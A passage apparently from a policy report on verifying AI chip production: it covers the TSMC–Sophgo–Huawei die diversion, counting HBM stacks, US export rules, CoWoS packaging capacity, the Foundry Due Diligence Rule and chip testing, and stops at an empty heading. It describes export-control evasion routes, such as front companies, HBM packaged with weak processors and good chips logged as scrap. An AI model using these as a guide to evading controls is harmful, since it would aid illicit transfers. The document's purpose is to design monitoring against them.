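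Both sides are partly right. TSMC had the design file and the masks, so its engineers could have recognised a large AI die, and it knew that the customer was Chinese. But it could not tell from the wafers that Huawei would be the user. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. An independent inspector with the same files would have been in the same position as TSMC, except that the inspector would have had no sale to lose by asking questions.

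TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, found the TSMC die in 2024 by taking apart a finished Ascend 910B. That October, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained one of its customers' chips, and it stopped shipments to Sophgo. In November, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI.

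By then Huawei had a large stock. A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last until about mid-2026. Teardowns can prove where a die came from, but only after someone obtains the finished product. If Huawei had put the chips only in closed government data centres, the diversion might never have been discovered.

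Shavit's directory might have exposed it sooner. The directory would have listed Sophgo as the holder of nearly 3 million dies, and inspectors could have asked to see a random sample. Sophgo no longer had the dies, so it would have had to explain where they were. However, the check would have taken place in China and required the Chinese government's consent.

The consequences so far have fallen mainly on Sophgo, which the Commerce Department put on its restricted trade list in January 2025. The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) imposed new checks on foundries and their customers. TSMC's position is unresolved. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion on sales of $500 million. Patel and colleagues wrote in April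 2025 that TSMC was being fined that amount, but Claims Journal reported the same month that there had been no public action. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) still called the penalty "potential". TSMC says in its annual report that it continues to cooperate with the authorities, and does not list the matter among its material legal proceedings.

An actual fine might be much smaller. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate paid $300 million to settle a case over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei. At the same ratio of settlement to sales, TSMC would pay less than $140 million.

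### The final product and its user

With the design files and production records, a monitor at a fab could establish the maximum number of AI dies of each design, when the plant made them, and where it sent them. The monitor would be less certain of the final product, because designers can change a chip after fabrication. When the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia blew fuses on existing A100 chips to slow their connections to other chips, as Allen describes. This turned them into A800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules changed a year later. Wafers of future A100s and future A800s would have looked the same at the fab. A cap on the total number of AI chips would apply to both models, but an export control agency would have to wait until final test to tell them apart.

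A monitor also cannot tell from a wafer who the final user will be. The fab knows its customer and a delivery address, and Sophgo was a real customer with a real address. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei kept using shell companies after the Sophgo case to obtain network switches and server processors from TSMC, with the processors made on its more advanced 5-nanometre process, but they show little of their evidence. If they are right, a monitor that counted only AI dies would have let those wafers through, even though each would free capacity at SMIC for making Ascend dies.

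## High-bandwidth memory production

Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so an inspector has much less work to do separating AI products from others than at a logic fab. A plant can also count individual HBM stacks, and each model of chip uses a fixed number of them.

### How a stack is made

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In a PC, data from the memory chips crosses the circuit board through a fairly narrow channel. An HBM stack has many more connections to the processor, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains. Some of those connections have to run through the memory dies themselves, which makes HBM harder to manufacture than normal DRAM. In outline, the steps are:

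1. The maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer and etches narrow holes into the silicon, at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Metal in the holes forms the vertical connections, known as through-silicon vias.
2. Machines grind down the back of the wafer, and a second etching step exposes the lower ends of the vias.
3. Technicians test the dies and discard the bad ones.
4. Bonding machines stack the dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor.
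5. The maker tests the finished stack and sends it to a packaging plant.

The details of the etching come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which restricts sales of the tools to China.

Testing before stacking matters because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. Losses during stacking also add up. If each of 12 layers has a 99 percent chance of bonding properly, 89 percent of the stacks will work. At 97 percent per layer, only 69 percent will. A monitor who estimated the number of stacks from the number of DRAM dies could be far off, so it is safer to count finished stacks after the last test.

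### The makers, and what changes with HBM4

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97 percent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers. The two Korean companies have over 80 percent of the market, according to *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래* (한, 2026). Micron estimates the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, figures that Epoch AI uses.

Before HBM4, the sixth and newest generation, makers used a DRAM process for the base die. The HBM4 base die does more work, so it needs a logic process like those used for processors. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process and SK Hynix uses TSMC's, according to the Korean-language report *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (권, 2026). *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Micron has confirmed TSMC will make Micron's next-generation base die. Samsung may also use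 TSMC for some customers, though 권 found no firm contract.

Base die shipments give monitors a second count of stacks, since every stack has exactly one base die. If TSMC ships a million working base dies to SK Hynix, SK Hynix can make at most a million stacks from them. To hide extra stacks, the two companies would have to falsify their records together. The check is weaker at Samsung, where one company would supply both numbers.

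Base dies also complicate the wafer count at the fab. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 they took up an estimated 50 to 60 percent of Samsung's 4-nanometre foundry capacity. Base-die wafers are for AI but carry no AI processors, so an inspector would need to record them separately.

Some base dies will soon suit only one customer's chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, which moves the memory controller out of the AI chip and into a base die designed for Nvidia's products. Another chip designer would probably have little use for stolen stacks built on such a die. Standard stacks are easier to divert because several companies' chips can use them.

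### How many chips the stacks allow

If a chip needs k stacks, S stacks are available and a share y of the packages come out working, then

number of chips ≤ yS/k

With y set to 1, the formula gives the maximum possible number of chips of that type. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, needs eight stacks, and Huawei has depended on foreign memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks. Dividing by eight gives a maximum of about 1.6 million chips, which matches their figure.

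The real number would be lower, because AI Frontiers applies no packaging loss to the foreign stockpile. Its estimate of what China could make with its own memory assumes that 70 percent of packaged chips work. At that yield, the 13 million stockpiled stacks would make about 1.1 million working 910Cs.

The ceiling is also a check on other estimates. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even if every chip used eight stacks, they would account for only 10.5 million stacks. The 2.5 million left under the ceiling would be enough for another 310,000 chips, yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. A packaging yield of 81 percent would explain the difference, as would use by other companies, such as Baidu, which AI Frontiers names as a buyer. Outsiders would need a record of the stacks to tell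 which explanation is right.

The result depends heavily on k. AI packages generally use six to eight stacks, according to 한. At six stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would be enough for almost 2.2 million chips. A monitor would need to know each model's design, and a designer could make more chips from the same supply of stacks by releasing a version with less memory.

Logic dies also limit production, and the lower of the two limits determines output. The 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for Sophgo were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, slightly fewer than the memory allowed. Once SMIC could add large numbers of its own dies, memory became the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 without smuggled memory. Epoch AI also considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. For China, a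 reliable count of HBM stacks would therefore be a better indicator of AI chip output than a count of logic wafers.

### The December 2024 controls

Until the end of 2024, the United States restricted finished AI chips but let Chinese companies buy most of the memory needed to make their own. BIS blocked those memory purchases with a rule it announced on 2 December 2024.

The rule defines HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by area in square millimetres. A stack that delivers 460 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres has a density of 4.2. The controls apply to densities above 2, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone so that designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

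Exporters need a licence to send such memory to China, Macau and other listed countries, including Russia and Iran, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere else. BIS normally refuses licences to supply Chinese companies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment to make their memory.

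An exception allows some sales below a density of 3.3. According to CSIS, only HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, qualifies, and the buyer may not use it for AI. Patel and colleagues say the ban starts above HBM2E, the next generation, but CSIS lists HBM2E among the prohibited types. CSIS is more likely to be right, since officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2.

The BIS control on HBM does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS was concerned about memory sold on its own, which a Chinese company could build into an AI chip. A finished package would already be subject to the controls on processors, which depend on computing performance. The exclusion also avoided a second set of rules for every AI chip and for the occasional consumer product containing HBM.

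That reasoning works for a powerful AI chip, but a package with a weak processor falls below the performance thresholds, and its memory is exempt from the HBM control because it is in a package. BIS anticipated a simple version of this problem, since the rule still covers HBM attached to a logic die that acts only as an interface. The rule has no equivalent provision for HBM packaged with a real processor that doesn't need it.

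### The 7 million stacks

The rule took legal effect on the day it was announced, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. AI Frontiers gives the same number for "the month before the restrictions came into effect". Both figures refer to December 2024, not November, because AI Frontiers elsewhere places the purchases between announcement and implementation.

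The two sources agree on 7 million stacks but disagree on the rest of the stockpile. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks to Samsung and the remainder to other suppliers and routes. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, with 6 million arriving before the announcement. Neither source provides customs records. AI Frontiers published five months later and may be repeating the earlier figure of 7 million, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

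AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. A rough upper limit is the $2.65 billion of HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four big American designers in that quarter, which works out to about $380 per stack if all of it was these stacks. A total between $1 billion and $2.65 billion is therefore plausible, and the lower end is more likely because other companies were also buying HBM.

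If the shipments did take place within a month, Samsung must already have had most of the stacks in stock or in production, given how long memory takes to make. American officials had been signalling the controls for nine months. An inspector with access to Samsung's warehouses could have seen the stock building up before it left and appeared in export statistics. The sales required no licence at the time.

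Industry sources told CSIS, cited by TrendForce, that Huawei believed it had stockpiled enough HBM for a year's production. Huawei's purchases therefore lasted well after the controls took effect, so monitors who started in 2025 would have needed to count existing stacks before estimating how many chips China could make.

### HBM inside other packages

Memory continued to reach China after the controls. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly supplied China with Samsung HBM attached to very simple processors. Because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the trade, believed it had stopped, but they did not rule out other sources of HBM.

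In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relates that one smuggler runs a chip design company whose processors are too weak for data centre operators to want. Packaging companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Southeast Asia join these processors to Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and the packages then travel to China as processors. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E stack there had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the memory for an AI chip with eight stacks costs $32,000.

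The main buyers are reportedly Huawei's customers. Huawei has told some of them that its next leading chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves.

The scale of this trade is hard to judge. TechRadar, quoted by Stan, pointed out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Whatever the scale, the rules have a gap. They consider only the processor's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, so the packages may comply with their wording.

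### Where to track the stacks

American rules already require some companies to count stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the conditions for exporting the older memory in *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. If the packaging plant does not belong to an American or allied company, it must return the finished packages to the exporter, which then compares the number of stacks inside them with the number it sent out. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must find the reason before shipping anything further to that plant or chip designer. If it cannot, it has 60 days to report the discrepancy to BIS.

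A requirement like this could apply to all HBM, although 1 percent is a generous tolerance. It would permit the loss of 10,000 stacks out of a million, enough for 1,250 Ascend 910Cs.

However, counting stacks would not have revealed the trade that The Information described, because every stack that entered the packaging plant would have left it inside a package and the counts would have matched. The plant would also have to record which logic die each stack was joined to. An inspector could then ask why a cheap processor was packaged with memory worth many times its price.

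The packaging plant is the best place for this check because its staff handle both components. A memory maker knows only what its customer says the memory is for, much as TSMC did with Sophgo, and a customs officer sees a sealed package described as a processor. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn packaging companies, among others, to look out for suspicious orders of advanced HBM. A warning would cost little, but it relies on companies to turn away business.

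Tracking should also begin at the memory maker and continue after packaging. If Huawei's customers buy their own HBM, Huawei's purchasing records will understate how many chips it can produce. And if the register stops listing an HBM stack once it is packaged, nobody will notice if the stack is later removed and reused in a different package.

### AI chips without HBM

HBM is a good marker of AI chip production only as long as AI chips need it. BIS says it is in almost all advanced chips for AI data centres, and AI Frontiers says every major AI chip maker uses it. But there are alternatives, which differ in how much of a model they can hold and how fast they can read it.

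The table compares them by how many units are needed to store a 1,000-gigabyte model, which has roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each. These counts exclude the extra memory needed to run the model.

| Memory | Example | Memory per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8 |
| On-chip memory | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 23 |
| On-chip memory | Groq LPU, first generation | 0.23 GB | About 4,350 |
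| GDDR, used in graphics cards | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 32 |
| LPDDR, used in phones and laptops | Qualcomm AI200 card | 768 GB | 2 |

On-chip memory is part of the logic die and is faster than HBM, but it takes up a lot of silicon. It is used mainly for inference (running a finished model) when customers want very quick answers. Cerebras also sells its machines for training. The machines keep the model in separate memory units and feed it to the processor in pieces, so they can train models much larger than the processor's 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory.

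These chips are a growing business. Samsung's foundry customers in 2026 include an LPU maker that is increasing production at 4 nanometres, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon*. LPU, or language processing unit, is Groq's name for its chips. Counting logic dies would catch these chips, which a count of HBM would miss. Each Cerebras processor takes up most of a TSMC wafer, and a large group of LPUs needs thousands of dies. The logic die count would have to include older processes, though, because Groq's first generation was made at 14 nanometres.

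LPDDR is cheap and plentiful but much slower than high-bandwidth memory. Qualcomm designed a data centre product for inference around it, the AI200, which it announced in October 2025 for sale in 2026. Patel and colleagues consider both LPDDR and GDDR unsuitable for large-scale inference and for the reinforcement learning now used to train leading language models. Given the AI200, that may be too strict about LPDDR for inference, but it is a reasonable view of training.

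GDDR is the more serious problem for monitors, because the chips that use it are already in shops. The RTX 5090, for example, is a gaming card that can also run and train smaller AI models, though its slow connections to other cards make it a poor choice for training the largest models. HardverFokusz's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) reports that the HBM shortage has led people in China to take these cards apart and put their processors and memory into AI accelerators. HardverFokusz is a small Hungarian site and gives no numbers, but the practice would make sense at current HBM prices. Counting GDDR would help little, because most of it goes into graphics cards for games.

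HBM is therefore a strong marker for the chips that companies use to train the largest models, and a weaker one for inference chips. Monitoring HBM would miss a group willing to accept slower training on gaming cards. Strict limits on HBM would also encourage more chip designers to do without it, so the share of AI chips that use HBM in 2026 is a poor guide to the share that would use it under an international agreement.

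New kinds of memory could blur the boundary further. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is turning to custom 3D DRAM because American sanctions block its access to HBM tools (Sohail, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*). SK Hynix is also recruiting engineers to design logic dies for 3D-stacked DRAM with American customers. The American definition of HBM would cover much of this memory because it is based on bandwidth density, not the industry's HBM standards. But if manufacturers build the memory directly on the processor, there may be no separate stack to count before packaging.

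## Advanced packaging

Logic dies and HBM stacks first come together on the packaging line. An inspector there can see how many logic dies go into each package, how large they are and how much memory sits beside them, which is usually enough to recognise an AI chip.

### How CoWoS works

The name, chip on wafer on substrate, follows the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes interposers on a 300-millimetre wafer. They have fine wiring on the surface and vertical connections that run down through the silicon.
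2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposers and join them with thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. Resin fills the gaps. Machines then grind the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and add larger bumps.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
5. Machines mount each assembly on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart for a circuit board. Many designs also have a metal lid.

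The best time to inspect a package is between steps 2 and 5, when the dies and memory stacks are in place and no lid covers them. After that, an inspector would need an X-ray machine or permission to open a sample. A few supercomputer processors and programmable chips also combine logic with HBM, so inspectors would still need a register of designs, but far fewer chips resemble AI chips at this stage than at the fab. A bigger gap is that inspectors watching only CoWoS lines would miss chips without HBM, such as gaming processors, which go through ordinary packaging lines.

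TSMC has two main versions of the process. CoWoS-S uses an interposer made entirely of silicon. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in a moulded layer, which suits larger packages. Epoch AI assigns CoWoS-L, at about $17,000 a wafer, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It assigns CoWoS-S, at about $12,000 a wafer, to Nvidia's previous generation and to chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. A monitor should count the two separately, because capacity for one can be idle while the other is in short supply. In mid-2025, CoWoS-S stock was building up while CoWoS-L supply remained tight.

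Packaging also takes up most of the time between the fab and the finished chip. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished chips have reached the packaging stage at any time, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. Inspectors who started at the packaging plants would therefore find most of the unfinished chips already there.

### CoWoS capacity

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The figures below are analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected, and the one for 2026 is a projection. The annual totals assume steady growth between the midpoints of the year-end ranges.

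| Year | Wafers a month at the end of the year | Approximate total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 310,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 645,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1 million |

At 16 Blackwell chips per wafer, a million wafers would be enough for 16 million chips before losses. The uncertainty is also large, since the high and low projections for the end of 2026 differ by 20,000 wafers a month, enough for 320,000 Blackwell-sized chips.

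Capacity is also only an upper limit on output, so a monitor would need the number of wafers actually processed. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers, including Nvidia, used 87 percent of capacity in 2025, with Nvidia alone using 58.5 percent. The other 13 percent, about 84,000 wafers, went to other customers or stayed idle. It would have been enough for 1.3 million Blackwell-sized chips.

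### Rival processes

Several other companies can join logic dies to HBM:

- Intel's EMIB places small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies, and needs no interposer.
- Samsung's I-Cube comes in one version with a silicon interposer and another with bridges. Samsung also makes logic dies and HBM, so it could produce an entire AI chip without involving another company.
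- Amkor's S-SWIFT replaces the silicon interposer with thin layers of wiring.
- ASE's FOCoS also uses thin wiring layers, with bridges in some versions. ASE's parent company owns SPIL, which already works on Blackwell.

The move to these processes makes finished packages a better unit for monitors to count than interposer wafers. Every process produces finished packages, but an EMIB package has no interposer, so a count of interposer wafers would miss it. Epoch AI's packaging data cover only CoWoS, so if Amazon or Google moved a chip to EMIB, its packaging would disappear from the estimates even if production stayed the same.

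Outsourcing packaging adds plants and so requires more inspectors, but it also gives monitors a second set of records, as HBM base dies do. When Amkor packages TSMC's dies, monitors can use Amkor's receipts as an independent check on TSMC's shipments.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The United States already uses packagers to check what fabs are making. In January 2025, after the Sophgo case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled AI chip for data centres. This presumption applies only to fabs and OSAT companies. Unless they overcome it, they must follow the AI chip licensing rules when they ship the product.

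A chip is controlled if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres.

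A fab cannot measure any of this on a wafer. BIS also found that contracts could forbid a fab from analysing the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. It therefore chose two simpler measures: the process used, which the fab knows immediately, and the number of transistors, which the fab and packager can work out together.

There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

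1. The designer is one that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorised, and provides a datasheet showing that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, and agree to let the fab report on them.
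2. The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package is below the transistor limits.
3. An OSAT company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limits apply to the total for all advanced logic dies in the final package:

| Export completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
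| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion; no separate figure |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The missing figure for 2028 may be an oversight. Another paragraph reverses the comparison, so read literally it applies the presumption to packages below the limits. The preamble makes the intention clear, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the paragraph unchanged when it corrected a different part of the rule in February 2025.

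BIS had previously told fabs to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It lowered that threshold after finding that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. It also worried that a customer might order dies just below 50 billion and have an OSAT company combine them into something more powerful. Counting the transistors in the whole package addresses this, but only the packager sees all of it.

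The approved list has 24 companies, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Amkor and ASE's parent. BIS chose them after a review. Other companies can apply to join, but they must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country are not eligible.

Real AI chips exceed the limits for the attestation routes, so they need a licence or an exception, such as the one that lets companies ship chips to each other for manufacturing. The attestations exist to separate other chips from AI chips.

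### Working a chip through the rule

The die that TSMC made for Sophgo is a good test. BIS allows a company to estimate its transistors as

transistors ≈ transistor density of the process × area of the die

The die measures about 665 square millimetres. At the commonly quoted density of 91 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, it would hold an estimated 60.5 billion transistors, twice the limit.

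Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC could not have attested to fewer than 30 billion transistors by this method, whether it packaged the die itself or sent it to an OSAT company. The presumption would therefore have stood, and TSMC would have needed a licence.

The estimate can be much higher than the true number, because few designs pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. In close cases, the company may count the transistors by running standard software on the design file. This die would have fewer than 30 billion transistors only if its real density were less than half the quoted figure.

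A smaller die of 300 square millimetres has an estimated 27.3 billion transistors. A package with one such die is below the limit, even with HBM, but a package with two has 54.6 billion and is well above it. The packager matters because the wafers would look the same at the fab in both cases.

The rule does not cover what happens after packaging. A customer could buy single-die packages and connect them on a circuit board, and each package would still be below the limit. The connections would be slower than those inside a package, so the system would be worse for training, but a large enough group could still be useful.

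### Industry objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American industry's revenue, asked BIS for a series of changes. Its most practical objection was about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the fab needs the OSAT company's attestation before it sends the wafers. The final package doesn't exist at that point, so the OSAT company can only attest to a plan. The association wanted BIS to drop this requirement for shipments to approved OSAT companies.

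That would leave the fab with no assurance before it shipped the dies. It would be better to keep the early attestation and require a second one for the finished packages. BIS already requires a count after packaging under its exception for older HBM, so this would not be a new kind of burden.

The association also asked for exemptions for products that it considered harmless:

- For chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, the obvious danger is that someone could put several in one package. The association partly conceded this by offering to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or comparable features, such as direct connections between dies.
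- Prototype wafers carry designs from several customers, usually a few hundred dies of each. The association suggested a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Without an annual ceiling as well, a customer with 20 runs could receive 12,000 dies.
- Fabs make test chips to check their own processes, and the packager sends them back. An exemption would be low-risk as long as the numbers sent and returned matched.

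Dummy transistors, which do no computing but help a fab make an even surface, are a smaller problem. The association wanted BIS to exclude them from the count. They would affect the count only if a company used the design file rather than estimating from die area. For the design-file method, BIS refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which leaves unclear whether dummy transistors are included.

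Two objections concern who may attest. The association said the rule did not specify whether a subsidiary of an approved OSAT company is also approved. This affects SPIL because the list names only its parent. The association also pointed out that companies that only test chips can join the list, although only the company that assembles a package can confirm its transistor count. Doosan Tesna and Ardentec, both on the list, are mainly testing companies. This objection is hard to rebut, but BIS could resolve it by accepting attestations only from the company that did the packaging.

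### Status in late 2026

In May 2025, under the new administration, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the same week in January, but the due diligence rule stayed in effect, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Authorised designers originally had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that designers from allied countries could meanwhile keep their status without worrying that it would expire. From January 2027, only designers that have applied will qualify, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that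 applies on the last day would lose its authorised status in late June 2027 unless BIS approves it first.

A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that group of countries because of the risk of diversion.

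이형두's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) explains that attestations by fabs and OSAT companies no longer work for designers that are located, or have a parent company, in the five countries or in countries of concern such as China and Russia. These designers can use only the designer route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says, less specifically, that the affected routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

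According to 이형두, the change aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering chips designed to stay under the transistor limit. An order from Sophgo would now fail before anyone counted the chip's transistors. The change also implies that BIS no longer considers an accurate transistor count sufficient when it distrusts the designer. Six of the 24 approved OSAT companies are Korean, and they may also lose business from legitimate small designers.

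There is little evidence that this rule has been enforced. None of the main cases that Miller & Chevalier describe from 2025 and the first half of 2026 was brought under it. Those cases involved design software, chipmaking equipment, and sensors and software for Huawei, with penalties from $36 million to $252 million. This could mean that companies are complying or that BIS has not found the violations. BIS has asked for another $215 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which would more than double its enforcement team.

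### What a packager can verify

A packager can count the logic dies and HBM stacks it receives, how many of each go into a package, and the packages it ships. It can also measure the dies. It gets this information from its own work, and an inspector could check it against the records of the fab and the memory maker.

To estimate a die's transistor count, the packager needs to know the die's area, which it can measure, and the manufacturing process, which it usually learns from the fab. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the OSAT company cannot make an accurate attestation without technical details from the fab. An inspector could confirm the process by cutting open a sample and examining the transistors under an electron microscope, but an exact count would still require the design file. For monitoring, the estimate from area and density is probably good enough, because it errs on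 the high side and reveals much less about the design.

Like the fab, the packager has to trust what the customer says about the end user. The rule's vetting form for authorised designers includes questions that might expose a front company, such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. But the fab, not the packager, has to submit the form and a quarterly report of the products and quantities sold.

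Those reports cover only authorised designers. The four largest American designers are on the approved list instead, so most AI chips never appear in the reports. To count all AI chips, a monitoring body would have to extend the reports to every designer and collect matching figures from the packagers.

The transistor limits also do not restrict trade in HBM packaged with weak processors. Such a package could contain eight HBM stacks and still be below 30 billion transistors, and the rule would not cover a processor made on an old enough process.

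## Testing and the identity of each chip

Staff at a packaging plant know how many chips they have assembled, but they don't know how many work until the chips are tested. Testing also lets a monitor start a separate record of each chip's history.

### What each test measures

If chipmakers find a bad die only after packaging, they lose the memory stacks joined to it, so they test at several points. In 2000 they tested high-performance chips twice, on the wafer and after packaging, according to a keynote at the chip-testing conference TestConX (2026). They have since added system-level test and burn-in.

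| Test | What it measures | Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test, before packaging | Whether each die's circuits work | A map of the wafer with a result for every die | Fab or test company, and the designer |
| Final test, after packaging | Function and performance of the whole package | A result and a grade for every package | Packager or test company, and the designer |
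| Burn-in | Early failures under heat and electrical stress | Conditions and failures | Packager or test company, and the designer |
| System-level test | Faults that appear only in conditions like real use | A result for every chip, with any errors | Packager or test company, and the designer |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Integration and Testing* explains that testers also have to check every link between the dies after packaging. Hurtarte (2025) shows two more possible tests for an AI chip in a CoWoS package, one on the separate die and one on the module. Each test would give a monitor another count close to the packaging line.

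KYEC, which tests Blackwell, offers all four tests in the table but does no packaging, according to TVBS. Its counts therefore provide a check on the packager's, although both companies work for the designer.

The designer probably has the most complete records. Silicon Semiconductor's *Advantest pioneers a new era of AI powered semiconductor testing* describes a data system from the equipment maker Advantest that Nvidia has chosen for testing Blackwell. The system uses results from one test to adjust the next test for each chip. It has to recognise the same chip at every step, so Nvidia may already have much of the data a monitor would want.

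### Counting the failures

Before wafer test, a monitor can only estimate the number of working dies from the number of candidate dies and a likely range of yields. Wafer test replaces that estimate with a count for each wafer, and final test does the same for packages.

The number is only as reliable as the count of failures. In ordinary production, the foundry decides or predicts the yield, and the designer gives the foundry all the test patterns, according to the lecture slides *Hardware Metering* (2018). If a plant tests a million packages and reports 50,000 failures when only 40,000 failed, it has 10,000 working chips recorded as scrap.

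Inspectors could retest a random sample of the rejects. If all 10,000 good chips were still among them, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 99 percent of the time. But a dishonest plant would already have replaced the good chips with old scrap. To prevent this, inspectors would have to identify each reject and make sure nobody presented it twice.

A dishonest designer could also set the test limits so strictly that good chips fail. Monitors should therefore count every unit that enters the test and keep rejects in the inventory count until they are destroyed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

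Chips that fail testing may also be usable. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, warn that a defective part may work correctly most of the time, which makes it hard to spot after sale. A buyer who cannot get AI chips legally might accept such a part.

A chip downgraded and sold as a cheaper model needs a different entry, because it still adds to the world's computing capacity and may fall under different export rules. The register should record the change of model under the same identity. If the plant only deleted the chip from the original model's total, the chip could disappear from the records.

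### Labels, numbers, keys and fingerprints

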